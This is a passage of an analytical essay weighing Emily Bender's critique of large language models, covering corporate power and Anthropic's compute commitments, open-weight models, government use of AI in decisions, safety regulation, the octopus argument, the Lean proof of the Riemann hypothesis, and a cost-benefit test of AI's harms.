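Small experiments can also mislead, because some improvements do little for a small model and a lot for a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who could afford only the smaller run might discard it. The history of the field fits this pattern, since many of AI's founding ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s, when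 nobody had the computing power to carry them out (MIT FutureTech, *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*).

Companies also keep their best methods secret. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In 2021 an outsider could read how Google had built BERT and lacked mainly the money to build something larger. By 2026 an outsider may lack the knowledge as well, which makes the exclusion worse than Bender and her co-authors described.

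Outsiders can catch up with old models quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Three years at that rate would be a 216-fold fall, which would reduce the cost of a $140 million training run to about $650,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the annual fall between 16-fold and 60-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few unusually inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, account for most of the difference. At any of these rates, a well-funded university could build something like today's models within a few years. By then, companies would have released newer models and made most of the decisions about them without the university's researchers.

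### A few companies, and the companies they depend on

In her encyclopedia article, Bender argues that power goes first to the companies that control data and computing infrastructure. Following Karen Hao and others, she compares them to empires that impose their view of the world, extract resources, exploit labour and watch their subjects. The comparison brings several complaints together, but it is loose because, unlike most subjects of an empire, a chatbot's customers can leave. Some of her evidence concerns other technologies. For example, her figures on surveillance come from a survey of research and patents on image and video processing. Contracts and prices are a better test of whether a few companies control the market for language models.

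Anthropic's IPO filings show how much computing a leading developer expects to need. The figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) and Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

| Item | Billions of dollars |
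|---|---|
| Purchase and lease commitments | 895.4 |
| Part of that total subject to conditions or termination rights | 213.8 |
| Estimated computing payments outside the total | 150–175 |
| Minimum owed to Google, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity | 121.3 |
| Minimum owed to Amazon on the same terms | 110.0 |
| Minimum owed to Microsoft on the same terms | 44.9 |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 |

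The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though some payments run until 2045 and revenue has been growing fast. Very few companies could persuade suppliers to sign such contracts, which supports Bender's claim that the leading developers are hard to challenge.

They also show how much Anthropic depends on other companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell AI products of their own, and Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) raises the question of how long developers can rely on competitors for computing. Running short of computing is also expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5 billion of short-term computing took Anthropic from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third.

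The partners' influence comes mainly from contracts rather than votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 per cent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes, while a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, so people who buy the shares cannot outvote the founders. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of the directors and may restrain the founders, but the public does not choose the trust's members. Much of the power in this case therefore belongs to a few people, whereas Bender usually writes about the power of a few companies.

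Investors expect the leading developers to make enormous profits. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). This valuation is weaker evidence of market power than the contracts are, because investors might expect Anthropic to dominate the market, or they might expect the market to grow large enough for several companies to prosper. They may also be wrong, and within a week the shares had fallen below their original price.

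Competition authorities have raised concerns about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers without finding that they break the law. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the deals Amazon and Google made with Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' own cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder to switch suppliers, give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners, and leave other developers short of computing power.

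Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It then decided that it could not investigate the three deals under its merger rules. It found, for instance, that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic's policy for their deal to count as a merger. In these decisions it did not rule on whether the market was competitive.

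Falling prices are the best evidence that the market for language models is competitive. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A monopolist could have kept more of those savings. But these prices are for an old level of performance, and customers who want the best models have fewer suppliers. Axios reports that when demand for Claude Code strained Anthropic's capacity, the company began charging its heaviest business users more.

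The leading AI developers don't control most of the world's AI computing either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of it probably goes to other uses. But companies are spending almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips, data centres and other equipment, so a new cloud company would face huge costs. A few suppliers can therefore control the computing that every chatbot needs, even when competition among chatbots is strong.

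### What a free model gives its users

Open-weight models reduce the leading companies' control, because people can run them without the developer's permission. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, October 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent but cost ten times as much.

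The best open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the start-up Moonshot AI, beat Ergo on two coding tests. Chinese developers have achieved this with less access to advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. An American company that raised its prices steeply would therefore risk losing customers to providers that offer open-weight models for little more than they cost to run.

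Most individuals still cannot run the largest of these models themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would pay a hosting company to run it, but they could choose among several, and no developer could withdraw the model from all of them.

Researchers benefit the most from open-weight models. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues further trained one from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked answers. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip per hour, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. A small university group can afford such an experiment. But Alibaba had already paid for the original training, and the worked answers came from a Google model,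 so the group still depended on two large companies.

Users can also change a model's behaviour. DeepSeek's R1, another Chinese model, avoided questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. Experts identified about 300 of these subjects, and the American company Perplexity trained the model on them and released a version in February 2025 that answered the questions. Users cannot do this to a model that stays on its maker's servers. But Perplexity could correct only the problems it knew to look for, because DeepSeek had not published the training data.

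Users of a free model have no say in what text the developer collected, what it paid data workers or where it built its data centres, because it made those decisions before they could download the model. They also cannot make the company release the next version. Bender and her co-authors wanted more people to take part in choosing what to build, and free access to a finished model only partly meets that demand. Projects such as Apertus and Olmo, which also publish their data and methods, come closer to meeting it.

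### When officials hand decisions to software

People can lose power to a system without wanting to build one. Bender cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 gave four reasons why software makes responsibility hard to trace: many people contribute to it, licences disclaim liability, people treat bugs as normal, and it is easy to blame the computer. Bender adds that somebody is still responsible, even if they are harder to find.

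*The AI Con* argues that governments are handing over decisions in this way. Hanna gave Hendrix the example of the permit software in Los Angeles. One of the two non-profits that bought it belongs to Rick Caruso, a billionaire who had run for mayor. The other's leaders include the owner of the Dodgers baseball team and the former basketball star Magic Johnson.

Suppose a family wants to rebuild a burnt house. A planner checks the drawings against the building rules, and the family or a neighbour can ask the planner for reasons and complain to an elected official. If software did the whole check, a supplier chosen by private donors would decide how to turn each rule into code, including rules that call for judgement, such as whether a fire engine has enough room to turn. A neighbour who disagreed might be able to ask only an official who could not explain the result.

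That did not have to happen in Los Angeles. California's governor presented the tool in 2025 as a way for owners to check their plans before submitting them. Used that way, it saves people time and takes little authority from planners. The danger would grow if the city dismissed planners because it had the software, and those who remained only had time to approve its results.

In a clearer example, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, used a language model in 2025 to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) reported that the program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The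 engineer specified in his instructions which kinds of work the model should treat as unnecessary. He therefore made a decision about veterans' care that would normally belong to people who knew the service, although officials still reviewed the list. Bender quotes Salvaggio, who calls such uses of language models "pretext generators", meaning that they supply a justification for something officials already want to do.

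In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a minister and make decisions on public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that if the decisions follow fixed rules, ordinary software can apply them, and if they require judgement, elected politicians who hand them to a chatbot are avoiding their duty. This is a good argument against a chatbot minister, but it does not rule out software that flags suspicious bids for an official to examine, since the official would still have to make the decision and defend it.

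Diella also shows that automated decisions still depend on people. Someone has to write the chatbot's instructions, choose the data it sees and decide when to overrule it, and a company seeking a contract could try to bribe that person. Similarly, the supplier of a school's tutoring chatbot may be able to change how it teaches in the middle of term, and teachers can object effectively only if the contract or the law gives them the right to.

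### Does talk of catastrophe serve the companies?

In a November 2026 interview with Duran, Gebru gave a more political version of Bender and Hanna's claim that warnings of extinction help AI companies. She thinks billionaires who say AI could bring either utopia or apocalypse are sending a "coded message" that the outcome will be good only if they control it. She linked the warnings to companies' plans to sell shares and their wish for defence contracts. Bender similarly argues that governments use talk of a race with China to justify helping their own companies.

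Fear of catastrophe could also produce rules that protect large companies. Suppose a law required every developer to pay $5 million for a safety audit. The fee would be 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and critics suspected him of trying to keep rivals out.

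The companies' response to proposed limits is better evidence of their interests than what they might gain in theory. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut their models down. It covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, so it spared most start-ups. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund a political group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted stricter rules. If warnings of catastrophe mainly served these companies, the companies would have had less reason to fight the laws that the warnings inspired.

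Anthropic is a harder case, because it both warns of catastrophe and sells the technology. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the company wanted California to lower its threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains its models more efficiently. The proposal therefore does not look like an attempt to burden only its rivals. Anthropic may still gain from a reputation for responsibility, but a rule can be good for the public even if a company benefits from supporting it.

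Gebru's account is also hard to test. She told Duran that companies had been amplifying the danger as their share sales approached, and were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. Anthropic went ahead with its sale two weeks later. If both selling and not selling count as evidence for the same motive, nothing the companies did about their shares could count against her account.

Believing that AI is powerful can strengthen the case for controlling the companies that make it. Consumer protection law and public ridicule might be enough if chatbots were only a con. But if they can do much of a skilled worker's job or cause a disaster, voters have good reason to demand inspections before release, legal liability, and a say in whether companies build the next model. This is why Bracy wants campaigners against corporate power to stop dismissing the technology.

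A single law can deal with more than one problem, even though attention to catastrophe can crowd out attention to wages or pollution, as Bender and Hanna fear. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. It also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers some of the access Strubell and colleagues called for in 2019.

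Bender and Hanna's suspicion is most useful when applied to the details of a safety proposal. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that the public can learn more about what happens inside the company. METR already had unusual access when it made its assessment, and it could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed evidence. But Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, a decision that a law could give to a regulator instead.

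## Which parts of the case depend on what the systems can do

Bracy's advice to attack corporate power without dismissing the technology works only if the argument about harms holds without Bender's claims about what the systems can do. Some of it does, but identifying which parts requires stating those claims precisely, because Bender has made more than one. In 2020 she argued that a language model cannot learn meaning from text alone. In *The AI Con*, she and Hanna wrote that the technology doesn't help most people. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

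### The octopus

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, set out the argument about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). NLU stands for natural language understanding. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as sounds, marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning links a form to something outside language. They define it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker uses the expression to get across (the communicative intent). A listener understands *e* by working out *i*. If someone in a stuffy room says "Open the window!", the listener understands by realising that the speaker wants fresh air.

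A language model's training text contains only expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of such text is enough for the model to learn which intents go with those expressions.

They illustrate this with a story. A and B, who both speak English, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it spots statistical patterns well and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with any object, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. A finds this reply meaningful, but she has supplied all the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks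 A, who has only some sticks. She begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

The octopus story shows that a listener's satisfaction is poor evidence that the speaker understands. Its claims about what the octopus could never do are less convincing. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies, because people always have new things to say, but a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases. For example, a child who has learned to carry digits can add two numbers that nobody has added before.

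Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They wrote that the task was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". By the time their paper appeared in July 2020, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Bender and Koller could reply that GPT-3 still did not know what the numerals stood for. That would preserve their claim that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, but the claim would then predict less about performance than they thought.

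The argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning from data that connect language to something else. They said that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what happens when a program runs, but granted that a learner equipped to recognise the unit tests found in collections of code, which state what a program should produce from a given input, would have "partial grounding". Developers now train chatbots on pictures, on people's ratings, and on problems whose answers a program can check, so the 2020 argument, even if sound, does not prove that a chatbot of 2026 has learned no meaning.

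### Understanding, reliability and usefulness

The capability claim combines three ideas: language models do not understand, their output is unreliable, and they are of little use. The first does not imply either of the others. A calculator understands nothing about money, yet shopkeepers rely on it for their accounts. An unreliable tool can still be useful if its mistakes are easy to catch. Someone who has forgotten a word can pick it out from five suggestions, even if four are wrong.

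Bender and Koller wrote that language models learn a reflection of meaning that is "very useful in applications". They also said that if models trained without any translated examples ever translated as well as models trained with them, it would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding.

If a system lacks understanding, people have a reason to expect mistakes in unfamiliar situations, such as the bear attack. But how often it makes mistakes, and how much they matter, depends on the task, so people have to find out by testing.

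### A proof, two rewrites and a quiz

The most striking evidence of usefulness is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. One version of it concerns an estimate that gives each whole number *x* a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This estimate predicts about 78,630 primes up to a million, and the true number is 78,498. Under the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

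On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed four things:

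1. The library states the hypothesis correctly.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in the library, and not an easier one that looks similar.
4. Several independently written checking programs accept the proof.

The proof also makes no hidden assumptions. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

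Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he also argued that AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge's own account, in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is that he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. On either account, the tool was useful because it helped an expert solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years.

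The proof is much weaker evidence about understanding, because a program can check a Lean proof purely by its form, without knowing what a prime number is. In 2021 Bender and colleagues wrote that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". They could say that the proof is such a task. But if these tasks include the most famous problem in mathematics, being limited to them no longer implies that the models can do little.

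On the day of the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a blog post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The title made fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots", although many people on social media thought he was insulting the models. Aaronson observed that authors had retracted several AI results that came without a Lean proof, but none that came with one. Results with a Lean proof are reliable because the checker rejects the model's mistakes, even if there are thousands of them on the way to a proof, but no program can check a chatbot's advice about a rash in the same way.

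Software falls between these cases. According to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to translate Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of that work estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). In a translation like Bun's, the old program shows what the new one should do, and tests catch many, but probably not all, of the differences between them. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the projects. Sumner created Bun, and Anthropic bought his company in 2025.

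Models are less impressive when they lack the answer to a question. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those it answered wrongly instead of declining. In tests from October and November 2026, the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

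These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out the questions a model answers correctly. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest, which makes 59 wrong answers. Another answers only 400 correctly but guesses wrongly on just 11 per cent of the rest, which makes 66. The second model is more cautious, but it gives slightly more wrong answers.

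The results support Bender's warning about fluent text, since a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. But all four models are LLMs, and their rates range from 4 to 59 per cent. If they all lack understanding, this cannot explain the difference. Developers can apparently do a lot to reduce guessing, and some have chosen to do more than others.

### "Any model of the world"

Some people treat such successes as a refutation of the phrase "stochastic parrot". Bender replied in her May 2026 essay that the phrase is not a hypothesis. She is right, because it names a kind of system. But the 2021 paper also makes claims that evidence could disprove. Shortly before the phrase appears, Bender and colleagues deny that generated text is based on an intention to communicate or on "any model of the world", and say that it can't have been. In her encyclopedia article, Bender also offers a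 similar description as "an alternative hypothesis". She suggests that LLMs only model how word forms are distributed in text, and that the people testing them mistake this for reasoning.

In an experiment published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a system trained only on sequences can form a model of something beyond them. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent.

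Memorised games could not explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it, and the model still predicted legal moves in those games almost perfectly. They also trained programs called probes to work out the position of the discs from the numbers inside the model. The best probe got about 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for a model with random parameters. When the researchers altered the numbers inside the model to represent a different position, its predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using this internal record of the board.

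This experiment proved less than Lakel (2025) claims in *From LLM to LDM*, which says it proved that predicting the next token produces models of the world. The moves determine everything about an Othello board, which has only 64 squares, whereas English text leaves out much of the world and includes many falsehoods. Even so, the experiment disproves the 2021 paper's "can't". Bender and Koller accept that people can talk about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems, so they can hardly object that a game board is not a world. Researchers still have to investigate how well an LLM models the real world. The experiment does not show that a model intends to communicate anything, so the denial of communicative intent still stands.

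### Weighing benefits against costs

For most of the harms case, usefulness matters more than understanding, because anyone who asks whether a cost is worth paying has to know what it buys. Bender and colleagues wrote that the risks and benefits of language technology "do not accrue to the same people". A fair test therefore has to look at the total and at each group separately:

net benefit = benefit − private cost − external cost

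Private costs are what users and companies pay themselves. External costs are the externalities that fall on everyone else.

This example uses an imaginary chatbot and invented figures, in millions of dollars a year. Users get a benefit of 100 and pay the company 40 for it. The company spends 30 of that on running the service. Other people get a benefit of 5, perhaps from better public websites, and suffer an external cost of 25 from pollution and lost work. Users gain 60, the company gains 10 and other people lose 20, so the net benefit for everyone together is 50.

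The table compares this chatbot with a worse one and a much better one. The fees, the company's spending and the benefit to other people are the same for all three.

| Invented case | Users' benefit | External cost | Net: users | Net: company | Net: others | Net: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak product, strong marketing | 35 | 25 | −5 | 10 | −20 | −15 |
| Useful product | 100 | 25 | 60 | 10 | −20 | 50 |
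| Very capable product | 300 | 100 | 260 | 10 | −95 | 175 |

The top row is close to the world *The AI Con* describes. Marketing has persuaded people to pay 40 for something worth 35, and only the company gains. If the systems were like this, critics would hardly need a moral argument against them.

The bottom row is harder to judge because its total is the best of the three, but other people are worse off than in either of the other rows. The chatbot now does many people's jobs, so its external cost has grown along with its benefit. The winners could pay the losers 95 in compensation and still be 175 ahead. Economists call such a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, which requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers. The losers are still worse off unless the winners actually pay, and the winners may have no reason to unless a law or a contract forces them.

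The total also counts every dollar equally, although a dollar matters more to a family that has lost its income than to a software company. If each dollar that other people lose counts three times, the useful product still has a positive total of 10 (70 − 60), but the very capable one's total falls to −15 (270 − 285). So a more capable system can be worse overall if its costs fall on people who can least afford them.

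A positive total is not enough if there is a better way to get the same benefit. Suppose a smaller system cost the same to run and gave users a benefit of 90, with an external cost of only 5. Its total would be 60, against 50 for the useful chatbot. This reasoning underlies the 2021 paper's advice to look for other ways of improving captions for deaf people. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" noted that the largest language models were usually too slow for live speech recognition anyway, and called for studies comparing the costs of language models with those of other methods.

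The test cannot settle every moral question. It treats taking something without permission as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh, but many people would say that a company needs permission first, regardless of the benefit.

### What happens to each claim

Some parts of the harms case are weaker the more useful the systems are, and others are stronger. The table compares the two extremes.

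| Claim | If the systems are nearly useless | If they are very useful |
|---|---|---|
| Companies used people's text without consent | Stands | Stands |
| Companies underpay and mistreat data workers | Stands | Stands |
| Companies do not document their data | Stands | Stands |
| The systems waste energy and water | Strong | Weak |
| Research on them is a distraction | Strong | Weak for technology, arguable for science |
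| People should refuse to use them | Easy to defend | Needs a stronger argument |
| Generated text deceives people | Limited by its quality | Stronger |
| Employers replace workers | Mostly through employers' mistakes | Much stronger |
| A few companies gain power | Lasts as long as investors believe in them | Much stronger |

The first three claims concern how companies build the systems. Someone in Nairobi who reads descriptions of child abuse for less than $2 an hour suffers just as much however well the finished chatbot works. But by themselves, these claims show only that companies should ask permission, treat workers better and publish what is in their data, all of which they could do while still building LLMs.

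Authors who did not consent to the use of their work may have a stronger legal case against the developer of a good model than against the developer of a bad one. A model that writes better novels does more harm to the market for existing novels, and that harm counts against the developer in a fair use case.

If a system is useful, the charge that it wastes energy is weaker, but a given amount of pollution does the same harm, whether to the climate or to families living near the gas turbines in Memphis. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a hospital warms the planet as much as a tonne from a billboard, though most people think the hospital's emissions are easier to justify. Similarly, someone who accepts that a short chatbot answer takes little energy and saves ten minutes' work will not think the energy wasted. But useful systems also attract more use, so their total emissions can grow even as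 the charge of waste weakens.

In their 2021 paper, Bender and her colleagues worried that work on large language models was misdirecting research. That work has since produced tools that people use, so the worry has held up badly as a prediction about technology. It may still be right about science, because a field can get excellent tools this way and learn little about how language works. The paper cites Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of search technology, who warned that researchers using language models might be giving up on theoretical insight and treating the models as "just some convenient technology".

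The claims at the bottom of the table become stronger as the systems improve, because they concern what people can do with a system that works. An extremist group that wants to fill a message board with imaginary supporters needs convincing text. An employer can profitably replace only those workers whose jobs the software does well enough. Amar Lakel, who studies communication at Bordeaux Montaigne University, makes a similar point about language models' influence on public debate. Lakel grants that the models don't understand as people do but calls this a tautology, since an artificial intelligence is not a human one. Lakel sees the danger in "an agent that functions" rather than "a tool that malfunctions", and argues that the public needs ways to find out whose views it reproduces and whose it leaves out. Although Lakel dismisses the best-known phrase used by Bender and her co-authors,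 their main complaints also included a worry about whose views a model reproduces.

### Mathematicians who object because the systems work

Some of the people best placed to judge what the models can do accept that they are capable but still object to what the companies are doing. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that LLMs could now solve major open problems in many fields, but called the companies' push to use these problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics". A week later, the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

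The medallists see famous problems as landmarks. Solving one used to mean that somebody had found a new idea, which others then explained, simplified and eventually taught to students. The solution was valuable mainly as a sign of new understanding, but a company that wants a headline needs only the solution. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce results without isolating the new ideas or citing the earlier work they build on, which raises questions of plagiarism. Other mathematicians then have to make sense of the results. In the terms of the weighing test, the company gets the publicity and leaves part of the burden to people outside it.

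Two of these complaints resemble Bender's. The medallists write that the companies use other people's work without proper credit, and that whether mathematics benefits will depend largely on "the humans in control of this new technology". But they expect AI to be able to help genuine mathematical study, and they do not call the systems useless. Their objection would have made little sense in 2021, when no language model was close to solving the problems they use to train their students.

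Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a long, unreadable proof cannot be real mathematics, but it doesn't address the complaints about credit and control. Nguyen's employer is also one of the companies the medallists were criticising.

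The Riemann proof sharpened the dispute two months later. It would run to about 60,000 pages if written out for people to read, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had first said 250,000 and later admitted that this was a joke. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that it is not a proof, because a proof has to give people insight. Even by that definition, the hypothesis is true and mathematicians can now build on it. The length may also be a temporary problem. Within five days there was a version of 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

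The sharpest political response came from the Association for Human Mathematics, a group opposed to relying on AI in mathematics. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes programs that investigate deep mathematical questions as "instruments of power in scientific research", now controlled by a few companies that urgently need democratic oversight. The association also doubted that anyone could be certain the proof was correct. The Lean certification removed that doubt the next day but did not address the objection about power. If anything, a correct proof strengthens that objection, because mathematicians who want such results will need access to a company's model.

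### Why Bender might refuse to separate the claims

Bender could answer that this sorting ignores how companies excuse present harm by promising future benefits. Critics who stop challenging the promises leave that excuse in place. Speaking to KIRO 7 in November 2026, she described workers losing their jobs "because their boss says a machine can do their job", which can happen even if the boss is wrong. She also worried that the money flowing into AI could help companies influence officials and turn their attention to hypothetical dangers.

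The history in her encyclopedia article supports part of this. Bender recalls that American funding for AI fell after a critical report in 1966, and British funding after another in 1973. Both reports contrasted great enthusiasm with disappointing results. Funders' beliefs about the technology therefore affect how much of it developers build, and so how much environmental and social harm results.

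Exposing hype can matter under the weighing test. Suppose a company convinces a government that the weak product in the first table will bring its users a benefit of 300. The government approves it, expecting a large gain for the country, but the result is a loss of 15. The people living beside the data centre might have won the argument if someone had measured the real benefit first.

But the excuse assumes both that the benefits are large and that large benefits entitle a company to impose burdens on people who never agreed to them. Critics can always challenge the second assumption, whereas they can successfully challenge the first only where it is false. A campaigner who argues that a data centre is wrong because chatbots are useless loses that argument when a chatbot turns out to be useful, even if the neighbours' air is as dirty as before. Kagan-Kans similarly feared that people who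 dismiss the technology will be unprepared for what it does.

Bender's standard for judging capability claims is also too strict for claims that a model is useful. Bender argues that companies extrapolate from a limited set of test questions to general abilities such as reasoning, and that their claims remain unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its answers. It is sensible to demand such a theory from someone who says that a model reasons, but there can be good evidence that a model is useful without one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they had good evidence that it did.

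Evidence that a system can do a task has to come from that task. Neither the Riemann proof nor the octopus thought experiment can show a housing benefits office whether a chatbot it is thinking of buying will tell claimants the right deadline. The office would have to try the chatbot on real claimants' questions, have its own staff check the answers, and decide beforehand who will compensate claimants who lose rent money because of a wrong answer.
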